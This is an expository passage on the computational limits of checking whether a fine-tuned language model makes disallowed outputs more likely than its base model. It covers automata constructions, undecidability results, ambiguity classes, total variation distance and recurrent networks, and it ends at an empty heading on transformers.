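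### From automata to language models

Comparing two language models string by string is at least as hard as the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata. The argument adapts a construction from Kiefer (2018) to turn any probabilistic automaton A into a tuned model M1, then compares M1 with a very simple base model M0.

Let k be the number of symbols that A can read. At each step, M1 stops with probability 1/(k + 1) and emits each of the k symbols with that same probability. After emitting a symbol, it updates its hidden state as A would on reading that symbol. When it stops, it adds an end mark, which is "!" if A would be in an accepting state and "." if not. M0 emits symbols and stops with the same probabilities as M1, but adds each end mark with probability 1/2. The disallowed set D contains every output that ends in "!".

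A string w with n symbols needs n emissions and one stop, so

M1(w!) = (1/(k + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ × A(w)

M0(w!) = (1/(k + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ × 1/2

The first factor is the same in both, so M1(w!) ≤ M0(w!) exactly when A(w) ≤ 1/2. The tuned model passes the stringwise comparison if and only if A(w) ≤ 1/2 for every w, and no algorithm can always decide that. With the example automaton from Daviaud and colleagues, k is 2 and the models compare as follows:

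| Output | A(w) | Tuned model (M1) | Base model (M0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b! | 1 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| ab! | 1/2 | 1/54 | 1/54 |
| aab! | 1/4 | 1/324 | 1/162 |

This tuned model fails because "b!" has become twice as likely. This violation was easy to spot, but for other automata the shortest violation may be extremely long, or there may be none.

The difficulty here comes entirely from the hidden state of M1. D and M0 are both simple, because the last symbol of an output determines whether it is disallowed, and M0 generates each symbol independently of the earlier ones.

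The stringwise comparison is still undecidable when fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. Suppose a new tuned model behaves like M0 with probability 0.999 and like M1 with probability 0.001, where the choice is made at random once, at the start. Its probability for any output w differs from M0's by 0.001 × (M1(w) − M0(w)). This has the same sign as M1(w) − M0(w), so deciding the new comparison would also decide the original one. The probability of any set of outputs rises by at most 0.1 percentage points.

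The total comparison is much easier for these models. M0(D) is 1/2, and M1(D) is found by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. In the example, let x be the probability of ending in "!" from the start state. One third of the time the model emits a, and then has a 1/2 chance of staying in the start state. One third of the time it emits b, after which "!" is certain. So x = x/6 + 1/3, which gives x = 0.4. The total harmful probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the probability of one harmful output has doubled.

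### Looser versions of the question

The emptiness problem is also why no algorithm can always determine whether a ratio bound holds for some constant C. Chistikov and colleagues call this question the big-O problem, after the notation for growth rates. In their proof, small differences accumulate over rounds of text generation. If A would be in an accepting state at the end of a round, the tuned model emits "acc" and starts another round. Otherwise, it emits "rej" and the output ends. The base model chooses between "acc" and "rej" with equal probability.

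Each time an output contains the string w followed by "acc", the ratio M1/M0 is multiplied by 2·A(w). If some string has value 0.6, for example, each repetition multiplies the ratio by 1.2, and 50 repetitions multiply it by about 9,100. The ratio then has no upper limit, so no finite C can bound it. If no string has a value above 1/2, the ratio never exceeds 2. A finite C therefore exists exactly when A passes the emptiness test.

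Even when a finite C is known to exist, no algorithm can always estimate the smallest one. Chistikov and colleagues show this by mixing the two generators. The new base model uses the fair coin 99% of the time and the automaton 1% of the time, and the new tuned model uses each half the time. No output can become more than 51 times as likely, because the base model also uses the automaton some of the time. The smallest C is at most 2 if A passes the emptiness test and more than 49 if it fails. An algorithm that could estimate the smallest C to within a factor of four would distinguish these cases and so solve the emptiness problem. For the same reason, no algorithm can always determine whether a system of this kind provides any differential privacy at all.

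The gap version of emptiness is also undecidable, so the difficulty does not come only from very fine distinctions, such as those that arise when (φ − ψ)² is tiny. In this version, as Daviaud and colleagues state it, the input is promised to satisfy one of two conditions, and the task is to decide which. Either some string has a value above 1/2 + ε, or every string has a value of at most 1/2.

A proof that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989 produces a very large gap. It starts from a counter machine, a simple computer that stores two whole numbers and changes each by at most 1 per step, yet can run any program given enough time. In a transcript of its run, each number can be written as a block of repeated symbols. To check the transcript, an automaton must check that each block has the right length compared with the one before it. The automaton has too few states to count long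 blocks, but it can compare their lengths by flipping coins.

To test whether two blocks of lengths i and j are equally long, the automaton flips a red coin 2i times, an orange coin 2j times, and a blue and a green coin i + j times each. If i = j, all four coins are equally likely to come up all heads. If i and j differ, either 2i or 2j is smaller than i + j, so the red or the orange coin is much more likely to come up all heads than the blue or the green. The automaton also checks whether i − j is a multiple of 12, which catches small differences. Together, these tests make evidence of a mismatch at least 2,048 times as likely as evidence of a match whenever the lengths differ.

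All-heads runs are rare, so the input has to repeat the transcript many times before the automaton reaches a decision. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies, which is 5.6 quadrillion for a run of five steps. As Rote shows in detail, if the counter machine halts, some string has a value above 0.99, and if it never halts, every string's value is at most 0.01. In the language-model version, fine-tuning either nearly doubles the probability of some disallowed output or cuts the probability of every disallowed output to at most a fiftieth of what it was, and no algorithm can always determine which.

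### Why exact equality is easy

If the question is whether M1(w) = M0(w) for every string, an efficient algorithm exists. The idea goes back to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's work in 1961, and Wen-Guey Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time version in 1992. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, describes a faster form of it:

1. Combine the two models into one weighted automaton whose value for w is M1(w) − M0(w). Its starting vector is M1's starting vector followed by the negative of M0's.
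2. Multiply the starting vector by the matrix of each symbol. Keep a resulting vector only if it is not a linear combination of those already kept.
3. Do the same with every vector kept, until no new ones appear.
4. Multiply each kept vector by the stopping probabilities. The models are equal if every result is zero.

Suppose M1 has one state, where it emits a or stops with probability 1/2 each. M0 does the same but alternates between two states. The starting vector is (1, −1, 0). Multiplying it by the matrix for a gives (1/2, 0, −1/2), which is not a multiple of the starting vector. Multiplying again gives (1/4, −1/4, 0), which is a quarter of the starting vector, so the search ends with two vectors. Every state stops with probability 1/2, so the product of each vector with the stopping probabilities is zero, and the models assign the same probability to strings of every length.

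The search always ends because models with n₁ and n₀ states have vectors with n₁ + n₀ entries, and at most that many vectors can be independent. If the models differ at all, they differ on some string of at most n₁ + n₀ − 1 symbols, which is 199 symbols for two models with 100 states each. The number of arithmetic operations grows with the cube of n₁ + n₀, multiplied by the number of symbols in the alphabet. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata*, also give a randomised version that runs quickly on many processors at once and returns a string on which the models differ, if there is one.

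The method does not work for inequalities. Checking a few vectors can prove an equality for all strings because, if two vectors each give zero, so does every linear combination of them. But if two vectors each give a negative number, their difference can give a positive one, so checking a few vectors does not guarantee that the inequality holds for the rest.

A developer can add an automaton that recognises D and use the same algorithm to check whether fine-tuning left the probability of every disallowed output exactly unchanged. Passing this check would be a valid guarantee, but the check fails if fine-tuning makes even one disallowed output less likely.

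### The largest possible increase for any set

Between exact equality and a comparison on D, one can ask how far apart two models are overall. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs:

d = max over all sets W of (M1(W) − M0(W)) = ½ · Σ |M1(w) − M0(w)|

A known d gives an additive guarantee without anyone having to define harm, because M1(D) ≤ M0(D) + d for every possible D. In the earlier example with three outputs, the probability of harmful output A rose by 0.01 and that of the safe output rose by 0.06, so d is 0.07. Like a ratio bound on all outputs, a bound on d limits useful changes as much as harmful ones.

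Kiefer (2018) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether d is greater than a given threshold. The two generators above show why. If A(w) ≤ 1/2 for every w, then every output ending in "!" is at least as likely under M0 as under M1, and the reverse holds for every other output. In that case d equals M0(D) − M1(D), which can be computed by solving linear equations. If any string has A(w) > 1/2, d is larger than this. An algorithm that could decide whether d exceeds this number would therefore solve the emptiness problem. Kiefer left open whether an algorithm can decide if d is greater than or equal to a threshold.

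Unlike the smallest C in a ratio bound, d can be approximated to any desired accuracy. Very long outputs have little total probability, so an algorithm can ignore them with only a small error in d, but they can greatly affect C because a ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. Kiefer's approximation algorithm needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time, and computing d to many digits is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

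A rough estimate of d is practical when the chain has no loops, which limits the length of its outputs. Kiefer samples outputs from each model and finds the proportion that are more probable under the other model, including ties in only one of the two proportions. Subtracting both proportions from 1 gives the estimate. About 88,000 samples from each model are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence.

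Recent work meets a stricter accuracy standard by keeping the error within a chosen percentage of d, so the estimate stays meaningful even when d is tiny. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) does this without randomness for mixtures of a fixed number of ordinary Markov chains, where each symbol depends only on the one before it and on which chain the model picked at the start. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised polynomial-time method for a broader class of models, including weighted automata that label the leaves of a fixed tree. Since a tree can represent a string of fixed length, this result should also cover hidden Markov models whose outputs all have the same known length. Fu notes that the barriers Kiefer found still apply to general hidden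 Markov models.

### What undecidability does and does not forbid

These results rule out a verifier that accepts any two finite-state models and always decides the stringwise comparison correctly. If fine-tuning made some disallowed output more likely, a program can still find that output eventually by going through the outputs in D, shortest first, and computing both models' probabilities for each. If there is no such output, the program will run forever. A guarantee requires confirming that no such output exists, and no program can do this in every case where it is true.

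No fixed method of proof can certify every pair of models that passes the comparison. If every such pair had a certificate that a computer could check, a program could search for certificates and violations at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. The program would then decide the comparison, which contradicts the fact that the comparison is undecidable.

No algorithm can calculate, from the descriptions of two models, an output length up to which checking is always enough. For testing equality, checking up to length n₁ + n₀ − 1 is enough. A cap on output length makes the comparison decidable, but it may still require too much computation. With two symbols and a cap of 100, there are more than 10³⁰ outputs of the maximum length.

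Undecidability means only that no algorithm can correctly decide every pair of models. It may still be easy to prove that a particular pair passes or fails. The undecidability arguments use pairs built to encode computations, and ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to produce similar pairs by accident. A verifier can therefore answer "don't know" for some pairs, as long as its other answers are always correct. Another option is to accept only restricted models, such as those with a limited number of paths for each string, for which some of these questions become decidable.

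## Which finite-state cases can be decided, and at what cost?

Comparing two models is simplest when both are deterministic, meaning that every output has only one path through each model. An n-gram model, which predicts the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens, is deterministic because its state is just those tokens, so the text so far determines the state. For two deterministic models, an algorithm can decide the stringwise comparison in polynomial time, even if D is infinite. The total comparison is easier still, and an algorithm can decide it for every labelled Markov chain.

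### Searching for a product above 1

Suppose a deterministic automaton recognises D. Such an automaton always has exactly one next state, and for a blacklist of words it needs roughly one state per letter on the list.

The algorithm first checks that M0 can produce every disallowed output that M1 can. If not, some ratio M1(w)/M0(w) is infinite and the comparison fails. Otherwise it runs the two models and the automaton side by side:

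1. Build a graph in which each node combines a state of M0, a state of M1 and a state of the automaton for D. For each symbol that both models can emit, draw an edge to the next combination.
2. Label the edge with M1's probability for that step divided by M0's. Stopping counts as a step too, so every node where the automaton accepts gets an edge to a common finish.
3. Delete all nodes that lie on no route from the start to the finish.
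4. Look for a route from start to finish whose labels multiply to more than 1.

Each disallowed output corresponds to one route, and the product along that route is M1(w)/M0(w). The stringwise comparison therefore fails exactly when step 4 finds something.

Loops make the number of routes infinite, but they are easy to handle. If the labels around a loop multiply to more than 1, repeating the loop enough times raises the product of any route through it above 1, however small that product was at first. If no loop has a product above 1, cutting a loop out of a route never lowers the route's product. A route with the highest product can then be found among those that visit no node twice, so it is no longer than the number of nodes.

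Bellman–Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm, finds both kinds of violation. It goes through all the edges repeatedly, updating the largest product found so far for each node. If any product is still growing after as many rounds as there are nodes, the graph contains a loop whose ratios multiply to more than 1. The usual version of the algorithm adds edge lengths. Taking logarithms would turn the ratios into lengths, but a computer would have to round the logarithms. Chistikov and colleagues, who use this kind of search for the ratio bound, multiply and compare exact fractions, so the method is exact and still runs in polynomial time.

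The smallest C for a ratio bound on D is the largest product of any route, and the same search finds it. If a loop has a product above 1, no such C exists.

Polynomial time here means polynomial in the number of states. Two n-gram models with the same n condition on the same preceding tokens, so combining them adds no states. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, n = 2 and a ten-state automaton for D, the graph has about 10,000 nodes and 10 million edges, and the search needs at most about 100 billion updates. With n = 3 and the 150,000 tokens of a modern vocabulary, each model has 22.5 billion states before D is included.

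### A fivefold drop in harm that fails the test

Suppose every harmful output is a harmful opening followed by any number of continuations, such as further steps in a recipe. The base model opens harmfully with probability 0.10, then at each step continues or stops with probability 0.5 each. The tuned model opens harmfully with probability 0.02, then at each step continues with probability 0.55 or stops with probability 0.45.

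Three edges in the graph matter. The opening edge has ratio 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, the continuation loop has ratio 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and the stopping edge has ratio 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. A path with n continuations therefore has ratio 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.1ⁿ = 0.18 × 1.1ⁿ.

| Continuations | Base model (M0) | Tuned model (M1) | Ratio M1/M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |
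| 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 |
| 18 | 1.907 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.909 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.001 |
| 30 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 |

The loop's ratio is above 1, so the stringwise comparison fails and no constant C bounds the ratio. Yet fine-tuning lowered the total probability of harmful outputs from 0.10 to 0.02. Only outputs with at least 18 continuations became likelier, and together they appear about once in 2.4 million answers from the tuned model, compared with once in 2.6 million from the base model. A bare "fail" would be misleading here, so a useful verifier would also report which outputs caused the failure and how probable they are. The tuned model would pass if D contained only outputs with up to 17 continuations.

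### Adding up the harm with linear equations

The total comparison works no matter how many paths an output has. For example, suppose the base model is the two-state chain described earlier. In state 1, it emits *a* and either stays there with probability 1/2 or moves to state 2 with probability 1/4. In state 2, it emits *a* or *b* with probability 1/4 each. D is the set of all outputs that contain at least one *b*.

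Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the finished output contains a b, given that the chain is now in state 1 or state 2 and has not emitted one yet. Then

x₁ = ½x₁ + ¼x₂

x₂ = ¼x₂ + ¼

The last ¼ is the chance of emitting b immediately, which guarantees that the output is in D. The second equation gives x₂ = 1/3, and the first then gives x₁ = 1/6. The chain starts in state 1, so M0(D) = 1/6.

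Suppose fine-tuning changes only state 2, where the probabilities become 1/2 for a, 1/8 for b and 3/8 for stopping. The same calculation gives x₂ = 1/4 and M1(D) = x₁ = 1/8. Since 1/8 is less than 1/6, the total comparison holds.

In general, there is one unknown x(q, d) for each state q of the model and each state d of the automaton for D:

x(q, d) = η(q)·F(d) + Σ T_s(q, q′)·x(q′, d_s)

The sum runs over all symbols s and next states q′. As before, T_s and η are the model's transition and stopping probabilities. The automaton's next state after reading s is d_s, and F(d) is 1 if d is accepting and 0 otherwise. If generation ends with probability 1 from every state, the equations have exactly one solution. A 100-state model and a 50-state automaton give a system with 5,000 unknowns, which a laptop can solve. To compare several categories of harm, a developer can write one automaton for each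 and solve the equations once per automaton.

The automaton for D must have only one accepting path per output, because otherwise the equations could count the same output several times. A deterministic automaton meets this condition, and every regular language has one, although converting a nondeterministic automaton to a deterministic one can make it exponentially larger.

The stringwise comparison fails in this example too. The output of six a's followed by a b has probability 63/32,768 in the base model and 72/32,768 in the tuned model, so it has become 8/7 times as likely. For k a's followed by a b, the ratio is roughly 3k/16, which grows without limit as k increases.

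Summing is easy because it combines all the strings before any comparison is made. The probability of a single string contains a product of matrices, one per symbol, and there are 2ⁿ different products for strings of length n over two symbols. Their sum is (T(a) + T(b))ⁿ, the power of a single matrix, and the linear equations add up these powers for all lengths at once. A stringwise violation, however, depends on a single product in a particular order, and the undecidability proofs rely on the freedom to choose that order.

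The total comparison is therefore exact and takes little computation for any finite-state model. An additive version of the comparison for single outputs is also decidable. If M1(w) exceeds M0(w) + δ, then M1(w) is greater than δ, and fewer than 1/δ outputs can have a probability that high. With δ = 0.001, there are fewer than 1,000 candidates. An algorithm can find them by following only openings with a probability above 0.001, and then check each one.

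### How many paths can one output have?

Without a margin, the difficulty of checking outputs one at a time depends largely on the models' ambiguity, which is the number of accepting paths for each string:

- An unambiguous model has at most one. Deterministic models are unambiguous, and so are some others in which the path becomes clear only at the end.
- A finitely ambiguous model has a fixed maximum. An example is a model that picks one of two n-gram models at random at the start and keeps using it, which gives two paths per string.
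- In a polynomially ambiguous model, the number of paths grows no faster than a polynomial in the string's length. The two-state chain above is linearly ambiguous, because it moves from state 1 to state 2 at most once, and a string of n a's does not reveal when. It therefore has n + 1 paths.
- In an exponentially ambiguous model, the number grows exponentially. This happens exactly when some state can return to itself by two different paths that emit the same string.

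An algorithm can determine a model's class in polynomial time. The class depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, so fine-tuning can change it only by adding or removing transitions.

The results below on the stringwise comparison come mainly from Daviaud and colleagues, and those on whether a ratio bound exists come mainly from Chistikov and colleagues. Some results depend on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory. "Open" means that these papers did not settle the case.

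| Paths per disallowed output | Is M1(w) ≤ M0(w) for every w in D? | Does any C give a ratio bound? |
|---|---|---|
| One in both models | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Fixed maximum in M1, one in M0 | Decidable | Decidable |
| One in M1, fixed maximum in M0 | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Fixed maximum in both | Open | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
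| Linear or other polynomial growth | Undecidable | Open |
| Exponential growth | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For fine-tuning, the rows where both models have the same ambiguity matter most. Two unambiguous models are easy to compare, but stringwise comparison of two finitely ambiguous models is an open problem. Ordinary hidden Markov models tend to fall in the last row. If every state can emit every symbol and move to every state, a ten-state model has at least 10²⁰ paths for a string of 20 symbols.

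### When only one model is ambiguous

If the tuned model has several paths per string and the base model has one, the loop argument still works. The algorithm tracks all of M1's paths for a string at once, alongside M0's path. It breaks them into a short route and some loops, which can repeat any number of times. If the loops repeat x₁, …, xₙ times, the two probabilities are

M1(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ · qᵢ₁^x₁ · … · qᵢₙ^xₙ

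M0(w) = r · s₁^x₁ · … · sₙ^xₙ

where i runs over M1's paths, pᵢ and r are the probabilities of the short routes, and the q's and s's are the probabilities of going round each loop once. If any loop is likelier on one of M1's paths than on M0's, repeating it enough times produces a violation. If not, repetition never raises the ratio, so the algorithm only has to check the short routes without loops. There are finitely many of these, but the number can be exponential in the number of states.

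The problem is much harder when the base model is the one with several paths. M1(w) then has to exceed a sum, so all the terms must be small at the same time. A loop that shrinks one term may enlarge another.

This example adapts one from Daviaud and colleagues. The base model starts in mode 1 with probability p or mode 2 with probability 1 − p, and the tuned model has a single mode. All three modes emit a's and b's until they end the output with "!" or ".", and D contains the outputs that end in "!".

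| Model | Emit a | Emit b | End with "!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, mode 1 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Base, mode 2 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/4 |
| Tuned | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

For an output with x a's and y b's before the "!", let t = 3ʸ/2ˣ. Dividing the probabilities gives

M0(w)/M1(w) = p·t + (1 − p)/t

This is below 1, so the tuned model is more likely to produce the output, exactly when t lies strictly between 1 and (1 − p)/p. If p = 1/2, the two limits are equal and there is no violation. For any other p there is a violation, because a power of 3 divided by a power of 2 can be arbitrarily close to 1, from above or below, without equalling it. At p = 0.49, the shortest violation has 19 a's and 12 b's, since 3¹²/2¹⁹ is about 1.014. At p = 0.499, it has 84 a's and 53 b's.

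These violations are very small. At p = 0.49, no disallowed output becomes more than 1.0003 times as likely, so the tuned model would satisfy a ratio bound with C = 1.001. The difficulty comes from requiring C = 1 exactly.

### What Schanuel's conjecture has to do with it

To handle such cases in general, Daviaud and colleagues run two searches at once. One goes through every combination of loop counts and will eventually find a violation if there is one. The other looks for a proof that there is none. It allows the loop counts to be any real numbers, so the possible violations form a region in n-dimensional space. It looks for a direction with whole-number coordinates in which this region has finite width. Only finitely many slices across that direction can contain whole-number points, and each slice has one dimension fewer than the region. The search repeats within each slice until nothing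 is left to check. Daviaud and colleagues prove that a suitable direction exists whenever there is no violation.

To confirm that the region has limited width, the algorithm must decide a statement about real numbers and exponentials. An algorithm has long existed for statements that use only addition, multiplication and inequalities, but exponentials make the problem harder. A computer can tell two different numbers apart by calculating enough digits, but if the numbers are equal, it will never find a difference and needs another way to determine when to stop.

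Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would largely rule out unexpected equalities. It applies to any n numbers z₁, …, zₙ for which no combination with rational coefficients equals zero, except the one with all coefficients zero. Under the conjecture, at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are algebraically independent, meaning that no non-trivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. This would imply, for example, that no such equation connects e and π. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that if the conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide every statement of the kind needed here. Daviaud and colleagues note that such an algorithm exists if and only if a weaker form of the conjecture is true.

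If the first search finds a violation, anyone can check it by arithmetic without assuming the conjecture. Only the guarantee that the procedure always reaches an answer depends on the conjecture.

If both models are finitely ambiguous, each side of the inequality is a sum. The region of possible violations then no longer has the shape the proof relies on, so Daviaud and colleagues left this case open.

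### Cutting off improbable paths

The stringwise comparison is undecidable at linear ambiguity, even if the base model generates every symbol independently. This follows from applying the earlier construction to Daviaud and colleagues' theorem that emptiness is undecidable for linearly ambiguous probabilistic automata. Previous work had proved emptiness undecidable only for quadratic ambiguity. Emptiness is decidable for finitely ambiguous automata, so the boundary of decidability lies between finite and linear ambiguity.

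However, the gap version of emptiness (is some value above 1/2 + ε, or are all at most 1/2?) is decidable for all polynomially ambiguous automata. The proof replaces the automaton A with a simpler one:

1. Choose a number N and build an automaton A′ that copies A but rejects any path that makes more than N random choices. A step that has only one possible next state does not count as a choice.
2. If A has |Q| states, A′ has at most |Q|ᴺ accepting paths per string. It is therefore finitely ambiguous, and an algorithm can decide whether any string has a value above 1/2 in A′.
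3. If one does, its value in A is at least as high, so the first case holds. If none does, and the paths removed never add up to more than ε, no string in A has a value above 1/2 + ε, so the second case holds.

It remains to show that some N makes the loss small enough. Let α be the largest transition probability in A below 1. A path with m random choices has probability at most αᵐ. In a polynomially ambiguous automaton, the number of accepting paths with exactly m choices is at most some polynomial P(m), no matter how long the string is. The loss is therefore at most

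Σ αᵐ·P(m), summed over all m > N

Exponential decay outpaces polynomial growth, so this sum approaches zero as N increases. With α = 1/2 and P(m) = m + 1, it equals (N + 3)/2ᴺ, so N = 11 is enough for ε = 0.01. If the number of paths were 2ᵐ instead, every term would be 1, and cutting off long paths would not give a useful bound.

The general bound on P(m) is much larger. Even for three states with α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, it requires N > 300, so A′ could have more than 3³⁰⁰ paths. The result shows that an algorithm exists but does not provide a practical one.

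It also doesn't carry over to arbitrary pairs of language models. An automaton can accept very long strings with high probability, so an error of 0.01 is small compared with those probabilities. But the probability a language model gives to a single output usually shrinks with every token, so for long outputs an error of 0.01 would be far larger than the probability itself.

### Does any ratio bound exist?

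Asking only whether some C exists removes some of the number theory, because constant factors no longer matter. For unambiguous models, only loops with a product above 1 can rule out a ratio bound. For finitely ambiguous models, Chistikov and colleagues start from the same formulas with loop counts, but allow both sides to be sums. Rounding the loop counts from real numbers to whole numbers changes each side by at most a constant factor, which a larger C can allow for. The question then becomes a statement about real numbers and exponentials, which is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. This argument fails when C is fixed at 1, because rounding could make a violation appear to satisfy the bound.

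A second conditional result covers bounded languages, in which every output consists of the same few blocks in a fixed order, each repeated any number of times. An example from Chistikov and colleagues has outputs made of m a's followed by n b's. Leaving out constant factors, the tuned model's probability is 0.6ᵐ·0.4ⁿ, and the base model's is

pᵐ·0.39ⁿ + 0.59ᵐ·0.41ⁿ

If p = 0.62, no output becomes more than about 1.013 times as likely. If p = 0.61, no bound C exists, because the ratio of new to old probability grows without limit on outputs with about 66 b's for every 100 a's. It grows by less than 0.02% with each additional a, so a test on short outputs would not reveal it. The answer changes somewhere between 0.61 and 0.62, and finding the exact point involves comparing logarithms.

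For polynomially ambiguous models, it is an open question whether an algorithm can decide if a ratio bound exists. In the earlier example with k a's followed by a b, the ratio grows because the tuned model has k equally likely paths, while most of the base model's probability comes from only a few paths. An algorithm therefore has to track both the number of paths and the probability of each.

Relaxing a comparison in this way helps more with some other kinds of automaton. A max-plus automaton adds the weights along each path and takes the largest total. Comparing two of these string by string is undecidable, but Daviaud, Purser and Tcheng (2023) proved in *The Big-O Problem for Max-Plus Automata is Decidable (PSPACE-Complete)* that an algorithm can decide whether there is a constant c such that A(w) ≤ c·B(w) + c for every string w. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory, though it may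 take exponential time.

### Models with a one-letter alphabet

If a model can emit only the symbol a, its outputs differ only in length. Even so, comparing two such models can be difficult.

To decide whether a ratio bound exists, an algorithm has to compare how fast the two models' probabilities shrink as strings get longer. Chistikov and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the probability of a string of n a's behaves like ρⁿ·nᵏ. Here ρ is the growth rate of the slowest-shrinking group of connected states that the model can pass through, and k + 1 is the largest number of groups with that rate on one path. Both values can depend on n. In one of their examples, the first model's probability behaves like n·0.5ⁿ at every length, while the second's behaves the same way at even lengths but like 0.25ⁿ at odd lengths. The ratio of the first to the second is unbounded only at odd lengths,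 so averaging over neighbouring lengths would hide the problem.

Patterns with different periods can combine into one with a very long period. Eight loops with lengths 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 use only 77 states, but their combined pattern repeats every 9,699,690 steps. The problem is coNP-complete, so every failure has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof is a length n. Even if n is enormous, a computer can quickly raise a matrix to the nth power by repeated squaring.

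The stringwise comparison is harder because constants matter again. The differences uₙ = M0(aⁿ) − M1(aⁿ) form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term after the first few is a fixed combination of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The comparison holds if no term is negative. The formula for uₙ can contain oscillating parts, which may repeatedly bring the sequence close to zero. Whether it ever becomes negative can then depend on how closely fractions approximate an irrational number. Daviaud and colleagues note that deciding emptiness for one-letter probabilistic automata is equivalent to longstanding open problems in number theory.

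AI systems solved many old problems in mathematics and computer science in 2026, so open cases like these may be settled soon. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 7. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a result on the number of states that two-way automata need, but none of the 40 titles is about comparing probabilistic automata or ratio bounds between weighted ones.

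## What changes when the models are neural networks?

A neural language model makes no hidden random choices. The text so far fully determines its next-token probabilities, so every output has exactly one path through the model. This property made the stringwise comparison easy for finite-state models, but it doesn't make it easy for neural networks, because their internal state is a list of numbers that can take infinitely many values at unlimited precision.

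### Recurrent networks can run programs

A recurrent neural network reads a text one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, studied a simple kind with one layer and fractions as weights. After reading the symbol sₜ, the network computes

hₜ = max(0, W·hₜ₋₁ + b(sₜ))

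pₜ₊₁ = softmax(E·hₜ + c)

Here h is the hidden state, p holds the probabilities for the next symbol, W and E are matrices, b(sₜ) is a vector that depends on the symbol sₜ, and c is a fixed vector. The max replaces every negative number with 0. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A single number in the hidden state can store the whole text, one digit per symbol. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 that networks with such memory can run any computer program. Chen and colleagues use this result to prove that no algorithm can always decide whether two networks are equivalent.

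For any program, we can build a network that writes only the symbol a and runs the program in its hidden state, one step per symbol. At each step, writing another a and stopping have the same score, so each has probability 1/2. If the program halts at step T, the score for stopping is one point higher at that step only, which raises the probability of stopping to e/(e + 1), about 0.73. A second network has no memory and always stops with probability 1/2. The two networks give every output the same probability exactly when the program never halts. No algorithm can determine whether every program halts, so none can determine whether every such pair of networks gives the same probabilities.

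The polynomial-time equality test for weighted automata does not work here, because it requires every update to be a matrix multiplication, and the network's update includes a max.

The stringwise comparison is undecidable too, because an algorithm for it could also decide whether two models are equal. It could check whether M1(w) ≤ M0(w) for every w, then whether M0(w) ≤ M1(w) for every w, and the models are equal exactly when both hold. In the example, checking one direction is enough to tell whether the program halts. If it halts, the output with T a's is 1.46 times as likely as in the network without memory, and every longer output is 0.54 times as likely.

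The total comparison was easy for every finite-state model, but a small change to the example makes it undecidable for recurrent networks. Let both networks choose between a, b and stopping with equal probability, and let D contain every output with a b in it. The tuned network also runs a program, and raises the score of b by one at the step where the program halts. If that is step T, M1(D) exceeds M0(D) by about 0.18/3ᵀ. If the program never halts, the two are equal, so deciding whether M1(D) exceeds M0(D) would also decide whether the program halts.

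For a program that runs for more than 20 steps, this excess is below one in ten billion, which is smaller than any realistic margin. If both networks always finish their outputs, an algorithm can decide the version with a margin. It lists outputs, shortest first, until the remaining probability is less than half the margin. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of listing to decide whether any output has a probability above a given threshold. They also prove that no computable function of a network's size bounds the length of its most likely output, so the listing can take unpredictably long.

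No algorithm can decide for every network whether it always finishes its output. Chen and colleagues build a network whose probability of stopping falls from 12% to 1.8% to 0.2% and keeps shrinking for as long as a program runs. If the program never halts, finite outputs get less than 15% of the total probability. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes this as probability leaking to infinite sequences. Training does not rule it out. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a network trained to a local optimum on the single text "a" still writes forever about 15% of the time.

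Capping the output length removes these problems, but the task remains hard. For networks that always finish, Chen and colleagues show that finding the most likely output of polynomial length is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in every case unless P = NP. Their proof turns a set of yes-or-no constraints into a network in which an output passes a probability threshold only if its symbols satisfy every constraint. This hardness arises even though each string has only one path through the network, whereas the corresponding hardness for automata arises because one string can have several paths.

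### Transformers under idealised assumptions

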